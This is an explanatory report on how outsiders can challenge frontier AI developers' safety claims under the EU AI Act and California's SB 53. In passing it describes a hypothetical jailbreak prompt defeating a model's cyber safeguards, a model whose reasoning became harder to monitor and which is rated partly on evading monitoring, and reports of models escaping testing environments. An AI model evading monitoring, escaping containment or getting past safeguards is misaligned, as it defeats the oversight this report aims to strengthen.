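# Statutory channels for challenging frontier AI safety claims in the EU and California

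## The two laws and the safety claims they put on record

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) require developers of the most capable AI models to state in writing how they manage severe risks from those models. Before SB 53, the governance of such models rested largely on voluntary commitments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

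A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model's risks are acceptable, that its safeguards work, or that the developer's staff follow those safeguards. Both laws contain procedures, here called channels, for challenging a safety claim before a public authority. In the EU, that authority is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. In California, the authorities are the Attorney General, who can seek civil penalties, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports and confidential summaries of risk.

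Suppose a developer releases a model with strong hacking skills and claims, in a report published the same day, that its safeguards keep the model's cyber risk acceptable. An independent security researcher finds a prompt that gets past those safeguards most of the time. The researcher can publish the finding, and the press may cover it. Getting an authority to act on it is harder, and depends on whether the law covers this developer and this kind of risk, whether the claim appears in a document the law requires, and whether any channel is open to someone in the researcher's position.

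### Which developers, models and risks the laws cover

The AI Act applies its safety duties to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office.

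A provider can contest the presumption. The European Commission's edition of *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the test, or after the provider learns that it will. The notification may include arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the class. If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment only after at least six months and only for new reasons. The article has no comparable procedure for outsiders who think a model belongs in the class, but the Commission can designate a model it learns of by other means, and nothing prevents an outsider from informing it.

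Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class, subject to trade secret protection. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so. Press coverage gives a rough idea of the companies concerned. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as makers of models that the EU rules reach, but did not specify which of their models carry the systemic-risk duties.

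SB 53 assigns duties according to a model's training compute and its developer's revenue. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above 500 million dollars in the preceding calendar year. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore come under the EU presumption but fall outside SB 53, regardless of its developer's revenue.

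It is hard to establish which companies meet the California tests. The most careful public count is in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by LawAI, a legal research institute. As of 26 January 2026, LawAI found two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only one large frontier developer, OpenAI. Brookings says the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs, so no existing model meets it, yet it also says the law covers five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

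The Brookings account is hard to reconcile with the statute. It treats high revenue as a separate basis for coverage, but revenue matters only if a company is already a frontier developer. If the computation threshold were as hard to reach as Brookings suggests, the law would cover hardly anyone. LawAI's count fits the text better, but it includes only what companies have made public. Google, Meta and Microsoft clearly pass the revenue test, but it is not known how much computation went into their models, and developers mostly don't disclose that figure. JD Supra's analysis of the law also found that few companies had disclosed passing 10^26 operations, and it cited a projection of around 30 models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

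LawAI's numbers are therefore best read as a minimum, and by December 2026 probably a low one. No newer comparable count seems to be public. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on putting SB 53 into practice, still listed which companies the policy should cover among the design choices facing California.

SB 53 does not require a developer to announce that it has crossed the threshold, and no state agency has to publish a list of developers that have. A developer that publishes a framework under SB 53 has in effect conceded that the law applies to it. If a developer publishes nothing, a challenger must first show that the law applies, and the evidence for that is on the developer's own servers.

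Both laws allow their thresholds to be revised. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold itself. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold.

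The laws also differ over which risks count. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU rules oblige providers of the most advanced models to address risks from cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. A claim about safeguards against hacking falls within those rules. SB 53 deals only with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms, and a cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. LawAI points out that an attack in which a person directs the model is outside the definition, whatever its scale.

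If the researcher's prompt mainly helps human criminals break into company networks, the EU rules plainly cover the developer's claim, but SB 53 may well not cover it. SB 53 might still apply in another way, because it also forbids a large frontier developer to mislead people about whether it follows its own published framework, and a framework may include commitments beyond the statute's requirements.

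### What developers must write, and who can read it

The AI Act states the duties of providers of systemic-risk models in general terms. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, test the models against hostile use, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents. The documents that record their safety claims come from the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet these duties. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission. A signatory writes a framework describing how it handles systemic risk in general and, for each systemic-risk model, a Safety and Security Model Report that sets out its case that the model's risks are acceptable. It sends both to the AI Office. The Code calls for publication only of summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or mitigate systemic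 risk.

California put more of the paperwork in public view.

| Document | Who must write it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: safety and security framework | Signatories of the Code of Practice | The AI Office; the public sees a summary at most |
| EU: Model Report | Signatories, for each model with systemic risk | The AI Office; the public sees a summary at most |
| California: frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Everyone, apart from redactions |
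| California: transparency report | All frontier developers, though only large ones must include risk assessments | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| California: summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | State officials with a specific need to know |

The California framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

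Frontier developers must publish the transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report has to include little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions and a means of contact. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with new models. The claim about safeguards in the example would therefore probably appear in a document that California law requires, provided it comes from a large frontier developer and concerns catastrophic risk.

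How much the researcher can do with that document depends on what the developer chose to write. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risk. Evidence that a developer broke its own rules or described them falsely points to a violation. But if the rules are weak and the developer follows them and describes them honestly, the researcher has little basis for a legal challenge and would mostly have to make the case in the press.

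Developers may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could still find the redacted passages during that time.

Outsiders have the least information about models that a company uses only in-house. The EU definition of a general-purpose AI model, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, although a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will meet the systemic-risk test. In California, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable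 schedule. The state's public records law does not apply to these summaries, so hardly anyone beyond the company and a few officials could notice an error in one.

### Why California chose disclosure

SB 53 followed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Critics had objected to SB 1047's new liability for harms from AI, its requirement that developers build a "shutdown" capability into their models, and its identity checks on cloud computing customers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom then called for an expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which came out in June 2025 and based its principles on "trust but verify". The following month, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that rebuilt SB 53 on the report's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed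 the bill on 29 September 2025.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain the idea as a division of labour. The state trusts companies, which hold most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get the power to check the companies' claims. How much of this checking the statute provides is disputed. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

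The text of the law supports ARI's position. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't require routine inspections of models or regular audits of frameworks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. For now, most verification depends on someone giving the state a reason to look, so it matters a great deal who can do that and how.

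### When the duties and powers began

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under Article 113, the duties of model providers applied from 2 August 2025, but the means to enforce them followed a year later. The article on fines for those providers and the chapter containing the rules on complaints, expert alerts and investigations apply only from 2 August 2026. In the spring of 2026, an outsider who doubted a safety claim could write to the AI Office, but had no procedure under the Act to invoke.

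The AI Office spent that year in private exchanges with providers about how they assess and mitigate risk, which the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The office still regards these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. But on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after those powers took effect, it sent providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

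The Act as adopted in 2024 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* still has a separate article for models already on the market. A provider could therefore respond to a challenge about an older model by saying that it does not have to comply yet.

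SB 53 had no such year of grace. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), though a few provisions start later. These include two annual reports, due from 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will summarise the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will summarise reports from employees. Both reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Until they appear, there are no official figures on how much the California channels have been used.

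### Who can object, and on what terms

Four questions decide what any of these channels is worth to the person who uses it.

1. Who may start it?
2. What must that person show?
3. Does the authority have to respond?
4. What can follow for the developer?

SB 53 provides that the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review incident reports from developers and "may" review those from members of the public, so the same event can get a mandatory review or none, depending on who reports it. Standards of proof also vary. A California employee who reports a violation needs "reasonable cause to believe" that it happened, which is much less than proof. The EU's AI Office can order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, or pay up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, whereas the Office of Emergency Services, in LawAI's reading, lacks clear powers to make a company change anything.

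The scientific panel has the most formal standing of any challenger. Its members can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a model. Under the Act, such an alert is one ground on which the Commission may designate a model as a systemic risk. California has no equivalent panel.

In the EU, downstream providers (companies that build an AI system on somebody else's model) can complain to the European Commission that the model's provider has breached its duties, including the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. They know how the model behaves in real products, but some may be slow to complain because they depend on the provider for continued access to it. SB 53 gives customers no special role.

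Employees see the most, so they may know that a test went badly or that a safeguard was never switched on. Often only they could compare a confidential summary with the facts. California's law focuses on protecting them from retaliation and gives the fullest protection to "covered employees", those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The EU's AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers.

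Watchdog groups and the general public can use only the channels that these laws open to everyone. In the EU, Gao (高) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), the Commission has set up a complaints tool under Article 85 that lets any person or organisation report a suspected infringement in the fields that the AI Office alone supervises. The security researcher in the example could use it, relying on whatever the developer had chosen to publish. In California, the public's only dedicated channel is for reporting critical safety incidents, and most kinds of incident qualify only if someone has already been harmed. A safeguard that fails in a researcher's test without harming anyone would not normally qualify. The researcher could still write to the Attorney General, but SB 53 does not require a reply.

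## How the AI Office reviews a developer's Model Report

A developer that has signed the Code of Practice makes its most detailed case for a model's safety in its Model Report. The AI Office can question the report and press the developer to improve it. But the office does not license models, and a model can go on sale before anyone there has read the report. Outsiders have no right to see the full text. To contest it, they must rely on what the developer has published and what they know the report must contain.

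Those requirements are in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which independent experts drafted. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it in full. The chapter has ten commitments, divided into numbered measures, and Commitment 7 covers Model Reports.

### What the report must contain

Measure 7.2 covers the safety claim itself. The developer must justify in detail why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and say what safety margins it used. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. Finally, it must describe how it decided to proceed and say whether anyone outside the company had input into that decision.

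The justification depends on criteria the developer has already set in its framework. Under Measure 4.1, the developer must define measurable risk tiers that refer to the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

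OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published both as the summary of its EU framework and as its framework under SB 53, illustrates what tiers look like. A model in the second cyber tier can, for example, automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the third can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help.

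The safety margin is an allowance for error. Measure 4.1 requires it to account for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests understated its capabilities, and that people bypass or disable the safeguards. The Code gives no figure and requires only a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". OpenAI describes one version in its framework. It has treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

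The rest of the report supplies the evidence:

- **Measure 7.1** asks for a description of the model, its training, its expected uses and its versions. The developer must also include a specification of how it intends the model to behave, with the topics it should refuse and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already write documents of this kind.
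- **Measure 7.3** covers the risk assessment and the mitigations. The developer must estimate each risk, compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, and report all relevant test results and how it scored them. It must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe the limitations of its safety mitigations.
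- **Measure 7.4** asks for any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers.
- **Measure 7.5** asks for information about wider changes in risk, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for humans to follow.

Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

The list is demanding, but it leaves the central judgement to the developer, which chooses the tiers, the margin and the argument connecting them. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Code specifies where developers must justify themselves but lets them decide what counts as adequate justification.

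A challenger can therefore attack a developer's evidence more easily than its standard for acceptable risk. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, and Measure 5.1 requires safeguards robust enough to withstand jailbreaking (prompts designed to defeat them). An outsider can test whether a developer meets either requirement, but the Code provides little basis for arguing that a developer accepts too much risk.

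### When the report is due and when it must change

Measures 1.4, 7.6 and 7.7 set the deadlines.

| Event | What the developer owes the AI Office | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It adopts or updates its framework | The unredacted framework | 5 business days after internal approval |
| It releases a model | The Model Report, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions | By the time of release |
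| It needs more time | An interim report without delay, then the full one | Up to 15 business days late |
| It deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update | An updated report | Complete before the change reaches the market |
| Something else undermines its justification | An updated report | Complete within a "reasonable" time |
| The model remains among its most capable on the market | An updated report | At least every six months |

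Under Measure 1.1, the developer must approve its framework at least two weeks before it releases the model. The AI Office should therefore know the criteria for acceptable risk no later than about a week before release. It may not receive the argument that this particular model meets those criteria until the day of release.

A developer can use the 15-day delay only if the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the material required by Measures 7.2 and 7.5, including the justification and the conditions under which it would fail. During the delay, the report can omit most of the evidence, including the test results and the description of the safeguards, so the office can read the developer's conclusion but has little to check it against.

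A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that meets the Code's criteria.

Measure 7.6 contains the update rule most useful to outsiders. A developer must revise the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been "materially undermined". Examples include one of the developer's own stated conditions coming true, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and a change in what the model can do. They also include developments that cast doubt on the original tests or greatly improve on their methods. A research paper could be such a development, so an outsider who publishes good enough evidence can in principle oblige a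 developer to reopen its safety case.

The rule is loose in practice because the developer is the first to judge whether the evidence is serious enough, and the Code does not define a "reasonable" time in days. Once the update is complete, the developer has five business days to send it to the AI Office, but that period starts when the company approves the update internally, so a slow approval process delays every later step.

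### What the AI Office can do with a report

Nothing in the Code lets the AI Office approve or reject a Model Report, and the office has no deadline for responding to one. The office can still test a report in several ways before using its formal powers.

The AI Office can ask for more samples from an evaluation, and under Measure 7.3 the developer must then supply a sufficiently large random set. These samples could show that the developer scored a test too generously. Under Measure 10.1, the Office can also ask for detailed descriptions of the evaluations and safeguards, a record of key decisions, and the developer's reasons for choosing a particular method. The developer must keep the main technical documentation for at least ten years after release.

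The AI Office can also send developers information it has learned elsewhere. When a developer identifies risks under Measure 2.1, it must take into account relevant information from the office or the scientific panel, whether they send it directly or publish it. If an outsider convinces the office that a finding matters, the office can forward it to the developer, who must then consider it. The developer might not have that duty if the outsider had emailed it directly.

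The AI Office can also issue guidance. Signatories accept in the chapter's recitals that the chapter should be read in line with that guidance, and the office chairs a Signatory Taskforce that works on applying the Code consistently. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company answers for systemic risk. The report includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Companies must describe in their frameworks how they allocate this responsibility, so outsiders can apply the same checklist to whatever part of the description a company makes public. A similar checklist would be more useful for risk acceptance under Measure 4.1, where developers have the most discretion.

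If a developer ignores the office's questions, the office has to move on to formal requests for information and, eventually, fines.

All of this takes expert staff. In a July 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs wrote that the AI Office employed few but exceptional people. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also complained that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. Mätzler reports that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. A Model Report may contain results from dozens of evaluations, and a small team will have to choose which to examine closely. An outsider's precise, reproducible finding could influence that choice.

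### What following the Code proves

A developer under challenge will probably reply that it follows the Code, but there is some confusion about how much that settles. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company adhering to it complies with the AI Act. The text of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious, stating among its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance.

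The wording of the Act also suggests a weaker effect. Article 55(2), as adopted in 2024, reserves the phrase "presumption of conformity" for European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards meant to follow later. It describes codes of practice only as something providers may rely on to demonstrate compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways.

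So a challenger can argue that a signatory did not do what the Code requires, or that it did and still broke the law by failing to deal with a serious risk. The first is much easier to show, because a measure such as 7.6 is specific and Article 55 is broad. The text seems to allow the second argument, but the AI Office may be reluctant to accept it, having endorsed the Code.

A signature alone proves even less, since adherence is what counts. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office acknowledged that signatories might need time to implement all the measures, such as those for cybersecurity. Signing may still bring some goodwill. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

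### Who has signed, and what the others must show

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Dweve, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Many of them probably do not have to submit Model Reports, because they make no model with systemic risk. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

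xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. For a challenge to a safety claim, the partial signature makes no difference, and xAI owes the AI Office the same Model Reports as OpenAI or Google.

Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice in the summer of 2025 and was still not on the list of signatories a year later. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on it either. A company that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 if it provides a model with systemic risk in the EU, and it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

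The Act does not prescribe a form for that demonstration, but in practice the AI Office seems to judge it against the Code. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, infers from the first requests for information that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. A non-signatory would be wise to produce something close to a Model Report, including a justification and the evidence for it.

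Outsiders have a harder time challenging a non-signatory, because it has not promised to list the conditions under which its justification fails, update its safety case every six months or publish a summary. A researcher would have to argue from the general wording of Article 55 and whatever the company has published voluntarily or under California law.

### What outsiders can see and do

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries where systemic risk makes this necessary. A signatory may remove passages to protect its safeguards and sensitive commercial information. If the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, the signatory need not publish a summary of the Model Report. The measure sets no date for publication.

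Measure 10.2 specifies that the summary of a Model Report should include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and mitigations. It does not mention the justification, the safety margin or the conditions under which the justification would fail. A developer can therefore comply without publishing the parts that a challenger would most like to test.

Developers can publish more if they want to, and Measure 7.7 allows them to deliver the Model Report to the AI Office through a public link. The large American companies publish a good deal, though in their own formats. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) has a page headed "Model Report" with short summaries of its models' capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards, and links to the longer system cards. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) points to the system cards the company publishes with major releases.

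The Code has no procedure for third parties to comment on a report. Measure 3.5 lists user feedback, bug bounties and dialogue with affected groups as examples of how a developer might monitor a model after release, so a developer may choose other methods. OpenAI's EU contact details for customers include a form for requesting model documentation and making complaints under the Code's copyright chapter, and a separate route for reporting security incidents, but they do not mention comments on a safety report.

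Careful readers can still compare the published documents with the Code and find questions they could answer only with the full report. Martino Lena does something like this with OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported in the card that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying on the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further decline in its ability to monitor that reasoning.

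Martino Lena uses the case to show that a judgement about acceptable risk can look like a technical finding. The case also matters for the Model Report, because the Code lists reasoning that humans find harder to read as an example of information that belongs in a report under Measure 7.5. OpenAI's framework puts a model in the second tier for loss of control partly because it can evade monitoring of its reasoning. A researcher could therefore ask the AI Office to check which tier OpenAI assigned to Astra, whether the safety margin reflects the weaker monitoring, and what further decline would invalidate the justification.

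Not every disclosed choice is a weakness. OpenAI also counted Astra's refusals as successes in certain capability tests, assuming that a model that declines a task might have been able to do it. Martino Lena calls this defensible, and any error it causes would overstate the danger. A challenger would do better to look for choices that make a model seem safer than it is.

An outsider can find another gap in OpenAI's published framework just by reading it. Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, and allows other criteria only for risks outside that list. The framework has tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before release.

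That view of the science may be sound, but it is hard to reconcile with the text of the measure. An outsider can only point out the discrepancy, but the AI Office can check whether the unredacted framework contains tiers that the summary leaves out.

### An example: new evidence against a justification

The security researcher introduced earlier has a prompt that gets past a model's cyber safeguards most of the time. Suppose the developer has signed the Code and its Model Report contains the following (all figures are invented).

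The report places the model in the second cyber tier. It calls the risk acceptable because a filter blocked 98% of harmful requests in the developer's tests. As a safety margin, the developer assumed that real attackers would succeed five times as often as its testers, which would let 10% of harmful requests through instead of 2%. The report lists conditions under which this justification would fail, including if any single method beats the filter more than 10% of the time.

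The researcher tries the prompt on 200 harmful requests, and the model complies with 140 of them (70%). That is seven times the rate the safety margin allowed for, and it meets the developer's condition for failure. Once the developer learns of the result, Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report within a reasonable time. If the developer can no longer call the risk acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to act, for example by restricting access and strengthening the filter, and then to assess the risk again.

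The researcher knows almost none of this. The system card may give the 98% figure, but the margin and the failure condition are in the confidential report. The most useful submission would include the model version, the date, a description of the requests, how the researcher judged success, the number of attempts, and the published sentence that the result contradicts. The researcher could then ask whether the result meets any condition the developer listed under Measure 7.2.

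The developer might answer that the 140 responses contained only techniques that anyone can look up, or that its account monitoring would have caught a real attacker. Either answer could be right. The AI Office could check the developer's answer against the full report and ask for samples, so the researcher should send the evidence to both the AI Office and the developer. The Code does not require either of them to tell the researcher the outcome.

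A developer can also change the criteria. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a published risk report in which Anthropic also disclosed that it had reworded its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the risk report, Anthropic's models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They plausibly would have met the old one.

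Anthropic disclosed the new wording and may have had good reasons for it. Outsiders can track such changes by keeping old versions of public frameworks and comparing them. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory that updates its framework must record how and why in a changelog. The AI Office receives it in full, and the public may get a summary.

### Secrecy and the record so far

Developers argue for a mix of openness and discretion. When Anthropic signed the Code, it called for public visibility into safety practices while "preserving private sector agility". OpenAI wants rules that are pragmatic, proportionate and flexible. Under the Code, the AI Office must handle what it receives under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act.

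There is a good case for withholding some of this material, because attackers could use a public list of the conditions that would defeat a safeguard. That argument is strong for the workings of a filter but much weaker for the criteria of acceptable risk, which OpenAI already publishes in part without obvious harm, and for the general reasoning that connects test results to a decision to release.

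Martino Lena also argues that, even with full access, the AI Office may not recognise a value judgement that a developer presents as a methodological choice. Lena proposes that the next revision of the Code include a public taxonomy, owned by the regulator, of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Developers would have to place each of their decisions in the taxonomy and state the principles behind it, but could still decide as they liked. The office could then compare companies and identify consistent outliers. This would help outsiders only if the developers' entries were public too.

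As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of the AI Office endorsing a Model Report, finding one inadequate or making a developer revise one. In August, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55 in the first requests for information. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the Commission was assessing AI companies' recent safety improvements and that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about a security incident. Neither the Commission nor the companies have said publicly whether any of this led a developer to change a Model Report.

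## Qualified alerts from the EU scientific panel

The scientific panel, a group outside the Commission whose 60 members mostly work in universities, can formally warn the AI Office about a particular model by sending it a qualified alert. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its investigative powers. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign that the panel had sent an alert.

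According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 68*, the panel's other tasks include advising on which models carry systemic risk, helping to develop tests and benchmarks, and supporting national market surveillance authorities at their request. Unlike an alert, none of these tasks obliges the AI Office to make a decision.

### What the panel must show

Under *Article 90*, in the European Commission's edition, the panel may send an alert if it "has reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51 and so belongs in the systemic-risk class.

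The standard of proof is low. Article 90 requires only "reason to suspect", which it doesn't define, and the panel doesn't have to show that harm is likely or that the provider broke a rule. The alert must still be "duly reasoned". It must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons, and any other information the panel considers relevant, including information it gathered itself.

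An alert about risk can concern any general-purpose AI model, even one the Commission has never classified, but it has to be about a specific model. The words "concrete" and "identifiable" seem to rule out a broad warning, such as a claim that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Article 90 doesn't explain "at Union level" either. A flaw that affects only one customer's product would probably fall short, while a flaw in a model that companies use across Europe could qualify.

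A qualified alert contests a safety claim indirectly. For example, a developer may state in its Model Report that a model's cyber risk is acceptable, and the panel may warn that the same model poses a concrete risk without mentioning the report. If panel members suspect that a developer misdescribed a test but the model itself seems harmless, neither ground for an alert applies, and they would have to raise the issue in their ordinary advice to the AI Office.

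An alert about classification is useful mainly for models below the Act's compute threshold. For these, the Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. They also include the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users have access.

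Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, partly on the outputs of a stronger model, and it writes exploits as well as models trained with far more computation. The compute presumption would not apply, but the panel could base an alert on the model's benchmark results. The Commission could then designate the model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, and the provider would take on the Act's systemic-risk duties.

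Under either ground, a provider could argue that an alert about an unreleased model is invalid, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out pre-release research models. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

### From first draft to decision

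The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The table assumes that all 60 seats are filled.

| Step | Who takes it | Condition or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Start drafting an alert | Members of the panel | None |
| Hold a hearing with outsiders | The Chair, through the panel's Secretariat | At least three members must ask for it |
| Request a provider's documents | The member leading the work | At least 20 members must agree, and the AI Office decides within two weeks |
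| Send the alert | The panel | At least 31 members must vote for it |
| Take measures or close the alert | The AI Office | Two weeks after it receives a complete alert |

Members can start an alert at any time on their own initiative. The Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors to help. It pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. An alert is most valuable when it concerns something the AI Office has not asked about, so members will probably not be paid for the most useful alerts.

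The draft then goes to a vote. The regulation requires a majority of all 60 members, so on a plain reading an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If ten members had to abstain because of ties to the provider, an alert would still need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%. The panel can add detail in its rules of procedure, which may allow a "silence procedure", in which a text normally passes unless members object by a deadline. This could make it much easier to reach a majority among 60 people with other jobs.

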